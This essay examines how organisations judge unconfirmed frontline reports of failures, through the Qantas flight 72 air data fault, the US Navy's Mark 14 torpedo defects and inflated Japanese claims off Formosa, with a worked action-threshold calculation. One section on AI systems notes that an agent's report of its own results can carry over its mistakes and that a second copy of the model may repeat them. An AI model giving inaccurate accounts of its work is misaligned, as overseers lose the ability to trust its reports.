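# How institutions weigh frontline reports of failures before they are confirmed

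## What a frontline report can show, and when to act on it

People who operate aircraft, weapons, medical machines and AI systems often report a failure before anyone can prove it happened, and the organisation receiving the report has to decide what to do in the meantime. One such report came from the crew of a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Hong Kong to Perth on the night of 12 September 2006. Warnings on their displays began changing faster than they could read them. On the overhead panel, the crew noticed a weak, intermittent fault light for one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. They switched off the air data part of that unit, the warnings stopped, and they recorded the fault in the technical log. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which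 reviewed the flight two years later, reported that maintenance staff had realigned the unit, tested it as the manufacturer's procedures required and found nothing wrong.

It went back because the same unit failed again on 7 October 2008, in the same aircraft, on Qantas flight 72. The unit sent out bursts of wrong values, or spikes. When one angle reading strayed from the others, the flight control computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike that arrived as this interval ended could get past this filter. The computers pitched the nose down twice. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on the accident, states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

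The maintenance staff had not been careless in 2006 when they reached the verdict engineers call "no fault found", which was the usual one. The ATSB's interim report *In-flight upset* (2009) reviewed the faults that crews had logged in these units across the airline's A330 fleet. In most cases maintenance found nothing, and the units then ran without further trouble.

### Symptoms, causes and the failure to reproduce

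The crew's log entry was a frontline report, in which someone who operates, uses or directly watches the system describes a hit, malfunction or misuse. Confirmation is the physical, forensic or logged evidence that settles whether the reported event happened and what caused it. Until confirmation arrives, the people who receive a report risk either a false alarm, which is acting on a fault that is not there, or a miss, which is failing to act on a real one.

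Most reports contain a symptom claim, which is what the reporter observed, and many add a cause claim, which is the reporter's view of why it happened. The two should be assessed separately because one can be right and the other wrong. *Sources of Failure*, a handbook chapter on incident reporting, describes hospital staff who told the US Food and Drug Administration that their patient monitors kept losing functions and blamed heat inside the casing. The manufacturer could not produce any heat-related failure in testing, but tests did trace one of the lost functions, the pulse oximetry display, to a malfunctioning circuit board. The staff were right about that symptom, whether or not heat contributed, and a manufacturer that rejected the whole report because it could not confirm the explanation would have missed the faulty board.

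Receivers can also misjudge the cause of what a witness reports. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, another handbook chapter, gives an example from the Concorde crash. The first people to interpret one witness's account attributed what the witness saw to the glow of the afterburners, when the fuel tanks were on fire. They dismissed other witnesses, who had described the true extent of the damage, as uninformed and exaggerating.

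Reproduction means making the reported fault happen again under observation, and it is very persuasive when it succeeds. How much a failed attempt proves depends on the type of fault. *Sources of Failure* distinguishes permanent faults, which persist, from intermittent ones, which come and go, and transient ones, which may occur only once. If an intermittent fault does not recur for a while, engineers may mistake it for a transient one and stop looking. US submarine crews who reported problems with the Mark 14 torpedo between 1941 and 1943 had to argue against a different kind of clean test result.

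Two things made the fault in the Qantas unit hard to reproduce. Once the abnormal behaviour began, it lasted until someone cut the power, after which the unit performed normally, so any unit that reached a test bench no longer showed the symptom. The unit's built-in tests could also detect almost every potential problem except this kind of error in the air data. After the accident, investigators shook the unit, heated and cooled it between −40 and +70 °C, and took it apart to test each of its nine modules, but they never made the fault recur. The flight data recorder and the memories of other computers on board confirmed the fault, having registered anomalies in this unit and none in its two neighbours. A clean test lowers the probability of a fault only to the extent that the test would have caught the fault if it were present.

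Some recurring faults leave a physical trace. After an AirAsia flight crashed in December 2014, Indonesian investigators traced a malfunction that had occurred 23 times in a year to a cracked solder joint, according to DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015).

### Recording, investigating, taking precautions and naming a cause

An organisation that receives a report has four decisions to make: whether to record it, investigate it, take an interim precaution, and name a cause. An interim precaution is a reversible step taken before the report is confirmed, such as a pause, a restriction or a rollback to an earlier version. If managers treat these decisions as the single question of whether the report is true, they will tend to demand as much proof for the first three as they need to name a cause.

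Institutions should record a report on the reporter's word alone, because recording takes only a few minutes and nobody can know at the time how useful the entry will be. The 2006 log entry and the aircraft's automatic list of fault messages from that flight didn't help the airline that year, but in 2008 the ATSB used them to recognise that the accident unit had failed before. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* recommends a trail of receipts that starts when a report comes in, because completed forms have turned up at the bottom of supervisors' desks and in waste-paper baskets. It also recommends that receivers who drop a report write down why, so that internal quality controllers and outside regulators can check the decision.

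An investigation takes skilled people's time, so it requires stronger grounds: either a plausible symptom or one so serious that even an unlikely account is worth investigating. The same chapter warns that pursuing the wrong reports wastes scarce resources and may convince senior managers that the reporting scheme is not worth its cost.

The evidence for a precaution has to be strong enough to justify the precaution's drawbacks, but it need not explain the failure. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* assigns this decision to whoever first receives the report, since disconnecting faulty equipment typically cannot wait for a full investigation. The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus alerted airlines on 14 October 2008, a week after the flight 72 accident, and the next day issued a procedure requiring crews to switch off a unit that showed the warning signs. Airbus had strong evidence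 by then that the unit on flight 72 had sent false values, but it did not yet know why, and the final report came more than three years later.

Naming a cause requires the most evidence. Under the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, investigators can call something a contributing factor only if it probably existed and probably had an influence, where "probable" means 66% or more. That threshold is higher than the civil courts' balance of probabilities and lower than the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt. For factors close to the event, the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* describes the overall standard as higher than that of an Australian coroner or civil court. The investigation of flight 72 met the standard for some parts of the causal sequence but not others. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement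 to the value of another. It could not determine the exact mechanism, so the precaution would never have been taken if it had required a full explanation. The ATSB judged a software bug, a hardware fault and radio interference each unlikely as the trigger, and had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

### The action threshold

An institution can calculate how strong the evidence must be to justify an interim precaution. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss that the precaution would avert, and C the cost of the precaution, which is incurred whether or not the fault is real. Waiting has an expected loss of p × L, so acting is better when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C/L. The ratio C/L is called the action threshold.

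Weather forecasters have long used this rule to decide when to issue warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering his cry costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call out whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely.

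Suppose a hospital group has bought a new model of infusion pump, and experience with other models suggests a 1% chance that the design has a fault that makes the pump stop without warning. One ward reports such a stop. Staff sometimes knock out a plug or misread a display, so suppose that 5% of wards would report a stop in a given month even if the design were sound, and 60% would if it were faulty. The report is then 12 times as likely if the design is faulty, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 12, from 1:99 to 12:99. That is a probability of 12/111, or about 11%. An independent report from a second ward multiplies the odds by 12 again, to 144:99, which is a probability of about 59%.

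Suppose also that, if the fault is real, leaving the pumps in use until an investigation ends would cause twenty times the loss of going back to the old model for the same period. Switching is then justified when the probability of a fault is above 1/20, or 5%. At 1% the switch is not worth making, but at 11% the expected loss from waiting is more than twice the loss from switching, so the first report already justifies the precaution. The second report does not change that decision. It is relevant to establishing the cause, but 59% would still fall short of the 66% that the ATSB requires.

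The rule assumes that the precaution works. If going back to the old pumps averted only half the loss, the threshold would double to 10%, and a single report would barely justify acting. Airbus met this problem within weeks. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same failure in a different unit, and the crew followed the new procedure. The unit stopped sending air data, including the dangerous angle readings, but its inertial part kept sending wrong values even though the crew had switched it off. Airbus issued a revised procedure on 4 January 2009. C can also be larger than it looks, because precautions carry risks. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* gives an example in which managers take an operator off duty after an incident, and the replacement may be tired or less well trained.

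A sound threshold also produces many false alarms. In the pump example, roughly nine in ten precautions based on a single report would prove needless, though the hospitals would still save money overall. People may nevertheless tire of false alarms, and Roulston and Smith modelled what happens when they do. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the probability at which warnings are issued, so warnings issued at 30% certainty get 30% compliance. If protective action costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold then rises from near zero to about 58%. That number depends on convenient assumptions, and they concede that nobody understands well how compliance responds to false alarms. The effect should matter most where a precaution relies on many other people, such as pilots who must follow a bulletin, and much less where one company can make the change alone.

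### Reports that share a source, and reports that nobody sends

Raising the probability from 11% to 59% was justified only because the two wards reported independently. More exactly, the second report must be 12 times as likely with a real fault as without one, even given the first report. If the second ward merely passed on what it had heard from the first, its message would be equally likely whether or not the fault was real, and the probability would stay at 11%. Intermediate cases are more common. Suppose the second ward has heard the rumour and now watches its pumps nervously, so it would report a problem 90% of the time with a faulty design and 45% of the time with a sound one. Its report is then only twice as likely if the fault is real, so the odds become 24 to 99 and the probability rises to about 20%.

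Rumour can make reports dependent, but so can shared training, even among people who have never spoken to each other. People with the same training learn to worry about the same things, and *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* notes that witnessing an accident often confirms concerns a person already had. A shared interest has a similar effect. In a US case about a collapsed trench, two officers and two employees of the company gave one account of how the trench walls had sloped, while two paramedics and a volunteer fireman gave another. The judge believed the three rescuers because each of the four company witnesses had a stake in the result.

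Instruments can be dependent in the same way. On flight 72, a single faulty unit set off a stream of warnings to the crew, most of them spurious, and maintenance messages about navigation, ground proximity warning and sensor heating. Tests found no fault in the computer that controlled the sensor heating. Anyone who counted each message as separate evidence would have wrongly concluded that several systems were failing.

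Two honest reports made separately may describe the same event or different ones. *Sources of Failure* points out that managers can spend a lot of time working out which. Two accounts of one event make it more certain that the event took place, but they are weak evidence of how often such events happen.

Silence from everyone else can also be evidence, but its strength depends on how readily people report. In the pump example, a ward with a faulty design sends in a report 60% of the time, so if ten other wards used the pumps for a month and reported nothing, a design fault would be very unlikely. If staff were ten times less likely to report anything, the figures would be 6% for a faulty design and 0.5% for a sound one. A report would still be 12 times more likely if the fault were real, so one report would still put the probability of a faulty design at 11%. But silence from ten other wards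 would lower that only to about 6%, still above the 5% threshold.

After the 2008 accident, Airbus and the maker of the reference unit told the ATSB that they knew of no earlier case. They added that they would probably not have heard about an event if a ground test had found no fault, which is what happened in 2006. Groups also differ in how much they report. In one British intensive care unit, nurses sent in 621 incident reports over ten years and medical staff sent in 77. This gap does not prove that doctors held reports back, because more nurses worked each shift and they had the most direct contact with patients, but it does mean that a lack of reports from doctors was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

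The absence of further cases is more informative when faults are recorded automatically. Airbus searched four years of stored fault messages from 248 aircraft with the same model of unit and found four matching flights. Three were the known cases, and the ATSB later judged the fourth unlikely to be related. The lack of other matches was good evidence that the failure was rare, because the search did not depend on anyone choosing to report it.

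### The frontline of an AI system

An aircraft's frontline is fairly easy to identify, but an AI system has several, and each sees a different part of the system. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model, and the AI operator is the person or organisation that runs a system based on it, though one company can be both.

Users see the answers, so they can report that one was wrong or that the quality has dropped since last week, which are ordinary symptom claims. They usually cannot see which version of the model produced an answer or what settings the developer changed, so a user who adds that the developer has secretly switched to a cheaper model is mostly guessing. Complaints also spread quickly online, and reports from a hundred users who have read the same post are not independent, like those from the nervous second ward.

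Testers inside or outside the developer come closest to reproducing a failure, because they can run one task many times and keep the transcripts. Most AI models generate text partly at random, so a single run without the failure proves little, and testers have to compare failure rates. Test conditions may also differ from everyday use. Companies that build a developer's model into their own products see many sessions at once and can compare one week with the next, but the failure may come from their own software.

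The developer's own staff can often inspect server logs, code and training records, so they are best placed to support a claim about the cause. But they also work for the organisation that the finding may embarrass. A victim outside the system, such as a firm that finds an intruder on its servers, can document the damage thoroughly but may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI system was behind it. It may also have no customer relationship with the developer through which to send a report.

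AI agents are the newest source of frontline reports. An agent carries out a task in many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and then reports its own results. People often rely on that report as an airline relies on a technical log. But the same model does the work and writes the report, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the report, and a second copy of the model checking the first may repeat it. In terms of the pump example, agreement between the two copies may count for far less than another factor of 12. A record of the agent's actions kept by separate software is a better check. For much the same reason, the ATSB learned more from the other computers on board than from the faulty unit's own memory, which had stored nothing from the minutes in question.

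## US submariners and the Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–1943

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo in American submarines when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and within weeks crews were reporting that it did not work. On 24 December the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets, the last four from an ideal position, and none hit. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an account by the Navy's official historian, describes several similar cases. The torpedo had three separate faults: it ran too deep, its magnetic trigger tended to go off too early, and its contact trigger often failed when it hit a ship. The last repair reached the fleet in autumn 1943.

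Complaints went to the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office in Washington responsible for weapons. The Bureau also ran the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, which had designed and tested the Mark 14, so it was judging complaints about its own work.

### The design and its peacetime tests

A Mark 14 weighed about 3,000 pounds and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. A hydrostat measured its depth from the water pressure, and a pendulum measured its tilt. Together they moved the horizontal rudders to bring the torpedo to the depth the crew had set and hold it there.

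The Mark 6 exploder in the warhead had two triggers. The magnetic trigger detected the distortion that a steel ship causes in the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed beneath a hull, the changing field induced a voltage in a coil, which released a firing pin. An explosion there would strike a warship where it had no armour. The contact trigger released the same pin when the torpedo hit something. A small propeller, turned by the water, armed the exploder after about 450 yards.

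Each torpedo cost around $10,000, and the torpedo station at Newport tested them in ways that allowed it to recover them. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's wartime history, describes exercise heads filled with liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. These heads had once weighed about the same as warheads, but the difference grew as the Bureau kept enlarging the explosive charge. In fleet practice, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either one, and nobody measured how far under the ship they passed.

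The exploder had even less testing. In May 1926 Newport used it to sink an old submarine. The Bureau's history says the first shot sank it, but The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, which defends the Bureau, counts two shots, one of which passed under the hulk without exploding. The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with the magnetic trigger at a target before the war. It also kept the trigger secret from the fleet, issuing a dummy version until the summer of 1941. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, written by a former commander of US submarine forces, at first only captains and torpedo officers were allowed to know how the real one worked.

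The Bureau of Ordnance had two warnings before the war. In 1938 half the torpedoes failed in a destroyer exercise off California, and many surfaced with mud on their heads, a sign that they had hit the bottom in water 90 feet deep. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate found signs of poor maintenance and gave them more weight than the mud. A year later the torpedo station at Newport reported unexplained early explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they proved inadequate.

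### Running too deep

In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to investigate the crews' complaints. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) quotes a submarine staff officer who took part in the team's drills. During one drill, the Bureau's torpedo expert turned a gyroscope backwards without telling anyone, and the officer noticed and corrected it. He recalled that the expert pointed out no faults in the crews' procedures, yet in his report he blamed the crews for all the torpedo problems. The Bureau then reaffirmed that the Mark 14 ran at its set depth.

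According to F. J. Milford's history of US torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, tests at the Newport torpedo station in October 1941 had indicated that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the station did not report this to the submarine commands. On 5 January 1942 the Bureau of Ordnance warned the fleet of a four-foot error in an older torpedo, the Mark 10, but not in the Mark 14. After more tests, it told the submarine commander at Pearl Harbor about the Mark 14 on 30 March and the submarine forces in general on 29 April. Newport attributed the error to its light exercise heads. By spring the Bureau accepted that the torpedo ran deep, but its estimate of the error was less than half the true figure.

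Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of submarines in the Southwest Pacific that spring, decided to measure the torpedoes' running depth himself. One of his captains, James Coe of *Skipjack*, had complained in a patrol report about travelling 8,500 miles through enemy waters to learn that torpedoes ran deep and mostly failed to explode. *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (Trotter, 2017) quotes Coe's view that the Navy could have learned this "any morning within a few miles of a torpedo station".

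Lockwood's staff hung a fishing net across Frenchman's Bay at Albany, Western Australia, and on 20 June 1942 *Skipjack* began firing torpedoes at it from 850 yards. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports three shots. Two torpedoes set for 10 feet made holes at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for zero made a hole at 11 feet. They ran 15, 8 and 11 feet too deep, an average of just over 11 feet.

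The Bureau rejected the result, arguing that the torpedoes had the wrong trim (badly distributed weight), and advised Lockwood to save his scarce torpedoes. The test did have weaknesses. Three shots with errors from 8 to 15 feet are too few to give a precise average, and even a slight current makes a net slant, so a hole 25 feet down the netting may be less than 25 feet below the surface. But a slanting net could not explain the third hole, because a torpedo running at the surface would have hit the top of the net at any angle. The objection about trim was more serious, since a nose-heavy torpedo does run deep.

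Lockwood answered that objection by repeating the test. His staff modified the exercise heads, and on 18 July the submarine *Saury* fired at the net again. Trotter counts five torpedoes, all running deep. The World War II Database lists four, set for 10 feet; one missed the net and three went through at 21 feet. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, ordered the Bureau to run its own tests, and on 1 August 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet deeper than set.

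Six weeks after the first shot at Albany, and nearly eight months after the first complaints, the Bureau conceded that the torpedo ran deep. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat by the time of the Albany test. Lockwood's test used a handful of exercise torpedoes, so even a modest chance that the crews were right would have justified a test much earlier. The Bureau still did not know why the torpedo ran deep, but crews could now compensate by setting it ten feet shallower than the depth they wanted.

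Newport had missed the error for so long because its depth recorder had almost the same error. Milford's account explains that water flowing past a moving torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. At 45 knots, the pressure at the nose exceeds the true pressure for that depth by the equivalent of 88 feet of seawater. Along most of the body it is slightly too low, and near the tail it drops further. Newport had moved the hydrostat towards the tail, where the low pressure matched that of a shallower depth, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down. The depth recorder, in the exercise head, also worked by pressure and sat where the reading was too low by almost the same amount. A torpedo running 10 feet deeper than its setting was therefore recorded as running at the set depth.

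Testing the depth recorder in a tank could not reveal its error, because it read correctly in still water. Newport also occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, it discounted the nets. This was understandable, because nets hang badly, but they provided the only depth measurement that did not depend on water pressure. The recorder's agreement with the torpedo was almost no evidence that the torpedo was running at the right depth, because both relied on pressure.

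### Exploding too early

Correcting the depth exposed the second fault, which was that the magnetic exploder could go off too early. A torpedo that ran far below a ship met the ship's magnetic field late, if at all. One that ran at the proper depth entered the field from the side, and the exploder could go off as much as 50 feet from the hull. Wave motion, which is stronger near the surface, could also set it off. The trigger responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, and it worked best where the earth's field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport. Near the equator, where much of the submarine war took place, the earth's field is closer to horizontal.

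Submariners estimated that about 10% of the torpedoes they fired exploded early, while the Bureau concluded from their combat reports that no more than 2% did. Neither could count early explosions reliably, because an explosion 50 feet short of a ship threw up a column of water that hid the target and looked like a hit through a periscope. Some captains reported sinking ships that were undamaged, so the reports the Bureau relied on listed some failures as successes.

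A trigger that went off early in one shot out of ten, the crews' figure, might still be worth having if the near misses it turned into hits outnumbered the early explosions. Milford believes the trigger was responsible for some, perhaps a large share, of the Japanese merchant tonnage that submarines sank before August 1943. The Bureau therefore tried to keep it and reduce the failures. It blamed badly adjusted generator brushes, had Newport redesign the power supply, and issued instructions for different magnetic latitudes.

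The attack by *Tunny* on 9 April 1943 made this position harder to defend. Its captain, John Scott, got between two columns of a Japanese convoy and fired ten torpedoes at three aircraft carriers, from 880 and 650 yards. The crew heard seven explosions, but all seven torpedoes had gone off early, and the carriers suffered only minor damage. Cox notes that the Navy was also decoding Japanese radio messages that described early explosions. Much like the net used to check the depth control, these messages provided evidence about the exploder that did not depend on what Americans saw through a periscope.

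A second article for the Naval Submarine League describes the exchanges that followed. On 27 April the Bureau conceded that the exploder was prone to going off early at depth settings of 12 feet or less, and recommended disconnecting the magnetic trigger and using contact shots instead. In early May it told King that effectiveness would rise by 10 to 30% if the torpedo armed after 700 yards instead of 450. King called this unacceptable. With that change, the torpedoes that *Tunny* fired from 650 yards would have reached their target unarmed. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch the magnetic trigger off. The next day the Bureau asked why. He replied that the device was ineffective and that it was impractical for captains to choose the conditions in which it was supposed to work.

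Nimitz's order came ten months after the depth correction exposed the fault. The Bureau of Ordnance's history dates it to 24 July, but Milford, Cox and the second League article all give 24 June.

The order did not cover submarines based in Australia. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie had taken over command there from Lockwood, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor. Christie had worked on the exploder's design and kept the magnetic trigger in use. According to the Bureau's history, he was dissatisfied with it but feared that the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war if his command gave it up too. Milford says Christie followed Nimitz's lead and stopped using the trigger in December 1943, but most other accounts say he did so in spring 1944.

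Many captains had asked for permission to disable the trigger long before June 1943, and the Navy had refused. Some did it anyway. Cox reports that they then overstated the size of their targets in patrol reports to justify using more torpedoes on each one. The ban thus gave captains a reason to falsify the records the Navy needed to evaluate the weapon.

### Failing to explode on contact

Crews had complained almost from the beginning of the war about torpedoes that hit and did not explode, but the other faults made these complaints hard to assess. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep often passed under the hull, so its contact trigger hit nothing, and one that exploded early never reached the ship. The faults could even cancel out, as when a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran beneath it and the magnetic trigger set off the warhead there, sinking the ship. Torpedoes came to depend on the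 contact trigger alone only after crews had corrected the depth and switched off the magnetic trigger.

Because the Mark 14 had several faults at once, sensible repairs looked like failures. *Sargo*'s captain disabled his magnetic triggers on his first patrol, 18 months before Nimitz ordered everyone to do so, and got into trouble for it. His change could not have shown whether he was right while torpedoes were still running deep, because a torpedo with only a contact trigger can't explode if it passes under a ship. Failures also seemed to increase after Nimitz's order. Continued failures after a repair do not show that the repaired fault was imaginary. To find out whether each fault was real, the Navy had to test the depth control, the magnetic trigger and the contact trigger separately.

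Lockwood had championed the crews' reports that torpedoes ran too deep, and in spring 1943 he wanted a simpler exploder to replace the Mark 6. He appears to have been slower to accept that the Mark 6's contact trigger was faulty, though the evidence is indirect. In mid-1943 his own command reported only nine contact failures and over 600 hits from more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. If those figures had been right, the trigger would have failed in roughly 1.5% of hits. The Submarine Force Museum also quotes his later recollection that the story of the submarine *Tinosa* was "almost unbelievable".

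On 24 July 1943 *Tinosa*, under Lawrence Daspit, attacked the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Daspit fired the first six torpedoes at awkward angles, and they left the tanker motionless. He then moved to within about 875 yards and fired single torpedoes square at its side. In the patrol report quoted by the museum, he recorded hit after hit without effect. The eleventh torpedo struck, turned right and jumped clear of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote. His crew had taken out six of the torpedoes and checked them before firing. After the fifteenth shot he kept one torpedo for the base to examine.

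By the museum's account, the last nine torpedoes all hit and none exploded, as many contact failures as Lockwood's mid-1943 report counted in total. Other counts differ. The Bureau's history mentions 12 claimed hits overall, and *Allied Warships* lists ten hits and eight duds, but both give 15 as the number of torpedoes *Tinosa* fired. The workshop at Pearl Harbor inspected the torpedo Daspit had saved and found nothing wrong. Like the bench test of the Qantas unit, the inspection could not have detected the fault, which appeared only in a collision at 46 knots.

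On 31 August, Lockwood had live torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an island in Hawaii. In most accounts the first two exploded and the third did not, although the second League article mentions only two shots, one of them a dud. These were too few shots to estimate the failure rate reliably, but the Navy now had a dud to take apart. A diver attached a line to the live warhead so that a crew could lift it. The firing pin had been released but had struck the cap too weakly to set it off.

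Officers at Pearl Harbor then dropped concrete-filled warheads fitted with exploders onto a steel plate from 90 feet. When the warheads hit the plate squarely, seven out of ten were duds. When the officers tilted the plate for a glancing blow, the exploder worked every time. The Bureau's history gives the height as 900 feet, which must be a mistake. A warhead dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed, but one dropped from 900 feet would hit far harder.

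The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides, creating about 190 pounds of friction, and could bend the guides. The contact mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces were almost twice as large because they rise with the square of the speed. Captains had learned to aim for a square hit as the best possible shot, so better aim made the torpedo more likely to fail. *Tinosa*'s first salvos had worked because they struck at a glancing angle.

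Ten drops give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 70% of square hits failed, nine duds in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, which supports the remark in the Bureau's history that *Tinosa*'s experience exaggerated the problem. But *Haddock* had a similar failure within a month, when it hit another tanker twice and then fired 11 more torpedoes at it without an explosion.

The Bureau ran its own tests at about the same time, firing torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay, and reached the same diagnosis. It preferred a stronger spring, while the submariners made the pin lighter, and it eventually combined the two. Meanwhile, captains tried to hit ships at an angle. On 30 September 1943 *Barb* left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every submarine leaving the base carried them.

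### The Bureau's side

The Bureau had some grounds for suspecting the crews, who did make mistakes. The *Council of American Ambassadors* article gives errors of preparation or adjustment as the general cause of some rarer failures, such as torpedoes that ran in circles or did not run at all. Some captains also reported hits with more than 60% of their shots, while others in the same theatre with the same equipment reported less than 10%. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a target's course or see what a torpedo had done.

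Those differences were weaker evidence against the crews than they seemed. A torpedo running ten feet too deep could still hit a heavily laden ship but pass under a lighter one, and a torpedo fired from a poor angle could explode when one fired from a perfect angle did not. Some captains probably were poor, as Cox allows, but the Navy also removed captains for lack of skill or aggression while their torpedoes were failing. It could not judge them fairly without first knowing how often the torpedoes worked.

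Torpedoes were also scarce, which made the Bureau reluctant to use them in tests. At the start of the war, factories were making about 60 Mark 14s a month, while submarines used an average of 160 torpedoes a month in 1942. The Navy had lost more than 230 others when it lost the Cavite Navy Yard in the Philippines. But the shortage also meant that each month of delay wasted a larger share of the supply.

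The fleet was also divided. Rear Admiral Robert English, who commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor in 1942, sided with the Bureau and blamed his crews' lack of initiative. Later accounts of heroic submariners fighting an obstructive bureaucracy leave out this disagreement and understate the Bureau's contribution to the final repair. They also tend to leave out that the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, eventually made much the same criticism as the submariners. In 1943 he told Newport that its failure to question untested designs discredited both the station and the Bureau, and he ruled that no torpedo device could enter service without tests that simulated battle.

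The Bureau's confidence also rested partly on the crews' own reports. According to its own history, the favourable figures from Lockwood's command were inaccurate. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* notes that post-war analysis of Japanese records reduced the number of ships credited to US submarines in 1942 from 211 to 109.

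## Reported hits: Formosa in 1944 and Patriot missiles in 1991

The American submariners who correctly reported faulty torpedoes were often mistaken about what they had sunk. Overclaiming means reporting more hits or successes than later evidence supports, and it can happen without anyone lying. It gives an institution a good reason to doubt reports from its own frontline. In October 1944, Japanese airmen returned from attacks off Formosa, now Taiwan, and reported a victory that had not happened. Their commanders made plans that depended on that victory.

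### The air battle off Formosa

From 12 to 16 October 1944, aircraft from a US force of 17 carriers raided Japanese bases on Formosa and nearby islands, and Japanese aircraft attacked the ships. Returning Japanese crews reported that they had sunk nearly the whole US Third Fleet. Imperial General Headquarters announced that the sunken ships included 11 aircraft carriers and two battleships. Newspapers celebrated, and Emperor Hirohito congratulated the army and navy.

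The attackers had sunk no ships. Their torpedoes had crippled two cruisers, *Canberra* and *Houston*, which the Americans towed away, and a few other ships had minor damage. Japan had lost more than 300 aircraft.

Many of the false reports came from night attacks. The Japanese navy had formed a unit called the T Attack Force (the T stood for "typhoon") to fly at night and in weather for which American pilots had not trained. Japan was short of pilots, so it filled the unit partly with novices from the army. On the night of 12 October they attacked by the light of flares while the American ships laid smoke and turned sharply away. Vice Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, who commanded the air fleet, noted that his aircraft caught fire almost as soon as they were hit. From a distance, a bomber burning on the sea could look like a burning ship. American gunners shot down eight aircraft that night and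 no American ship was lost, so some of the fires the attackers reported as hits may have been their own aircraft.

The airmen with the best view of an attack were the least likely to return. On 13 October six bombers got through to the carriers around *Franklin* and dropped four torpedoes, all of which missed. Gunners shot down all six, one of which glanced off *Franklin*'s flight deck and slid into the water. Nobody aboard the bombers could report the misses, and a crew watching from further away could have mistaken that crash for a successful attack.

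Even careful observers will overclaim heavily when real hits are rare. Suppose crews report a hit after 80% of real hits and after 20% of misses. If 50 out of 100 attacks succeed, the crews report 40 real hits and 10 false ones, and the total happens to be correct. If only five succeed, they report four real hits and 19 false ones. That total is nearly five times the real number, even though the crews are observing as carefully as before. A commander who learned to trust his crews' totals during a successful campaign can therefore be badly misled by them when most attacks fail.

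Some naval commanders doubted the reports from the start. But even the doubters, including Admiral Soemu Toyoda, commander of the Combined Fleet, believed that the airmen had won some victory. Assuming a smaller victory than the one reported would have been reasonable if the crews had exaggerated a real success, but their observations were too poor to show that there had been one.

The Americans also tried to exploit Japanese optimism. Admiral William Halsey, who commanded the Third Fleet, used the two damaged cruisers and their escorts as bait and had urgent radio messages sent on open channels. He hoped that the Japanese would intercept the messages and send their fleet to attack. The Japanese could have taken the messages as confirmation of the airmen's story, even though they came from an enemy who wanted them to believe it. By the evening of 16 October, Japanese reconnaissance aircraft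 had seen how much of the American fleet remained, and no surface battle followed.

Belief in the victory nevertheless influenced what Japan did next. Toyoda ordered an all-out pursuit of the supposedly beaten fleet. The army had planned to fight its main battle for the Philippines on Luzon, the largest island. With the American carriers apparently out of action, it decided instead to fight for Leyte, where American troops landed on 20 October, and sent reinforcements there by sea. But the carriers were intact, and the Formosa battle had used up many of the airmen Japan needed to protect its own ships. Toyoda later said the Philippine operation failed primarily because Japan was weak in the air.

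Moving an army to another island is much harder to undo than an interim precaution, so the commanders needed stronger evidence than they would have needed to investigate a claim. Japan's own reconnaissance offered a better check on the airmen's claims than interviewing them further.

### Grading claims

Armed forces learned to distinguish what a crew claimed from what headquarters credited. A British Admiralty committee graded each attack on a German U-boat, from "known sunk" and "probably sunk", through degrees of damage, to no damage. It had other grades for attacks with insufficient evidence of damage and for attacks where there may have been no submarine. Prisoners from a U-boat left little doubt that it had sunk, but oil on the surface could come from a sunken boat, a damaged one or a crew trying to fake its own destruction.

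The same grade could inform different decisions. If a U-boat was graded "probably sunk", an escort commander might keep searching for it, while a planner estimating how many U-boats remained could count it as a fraction of a loss.

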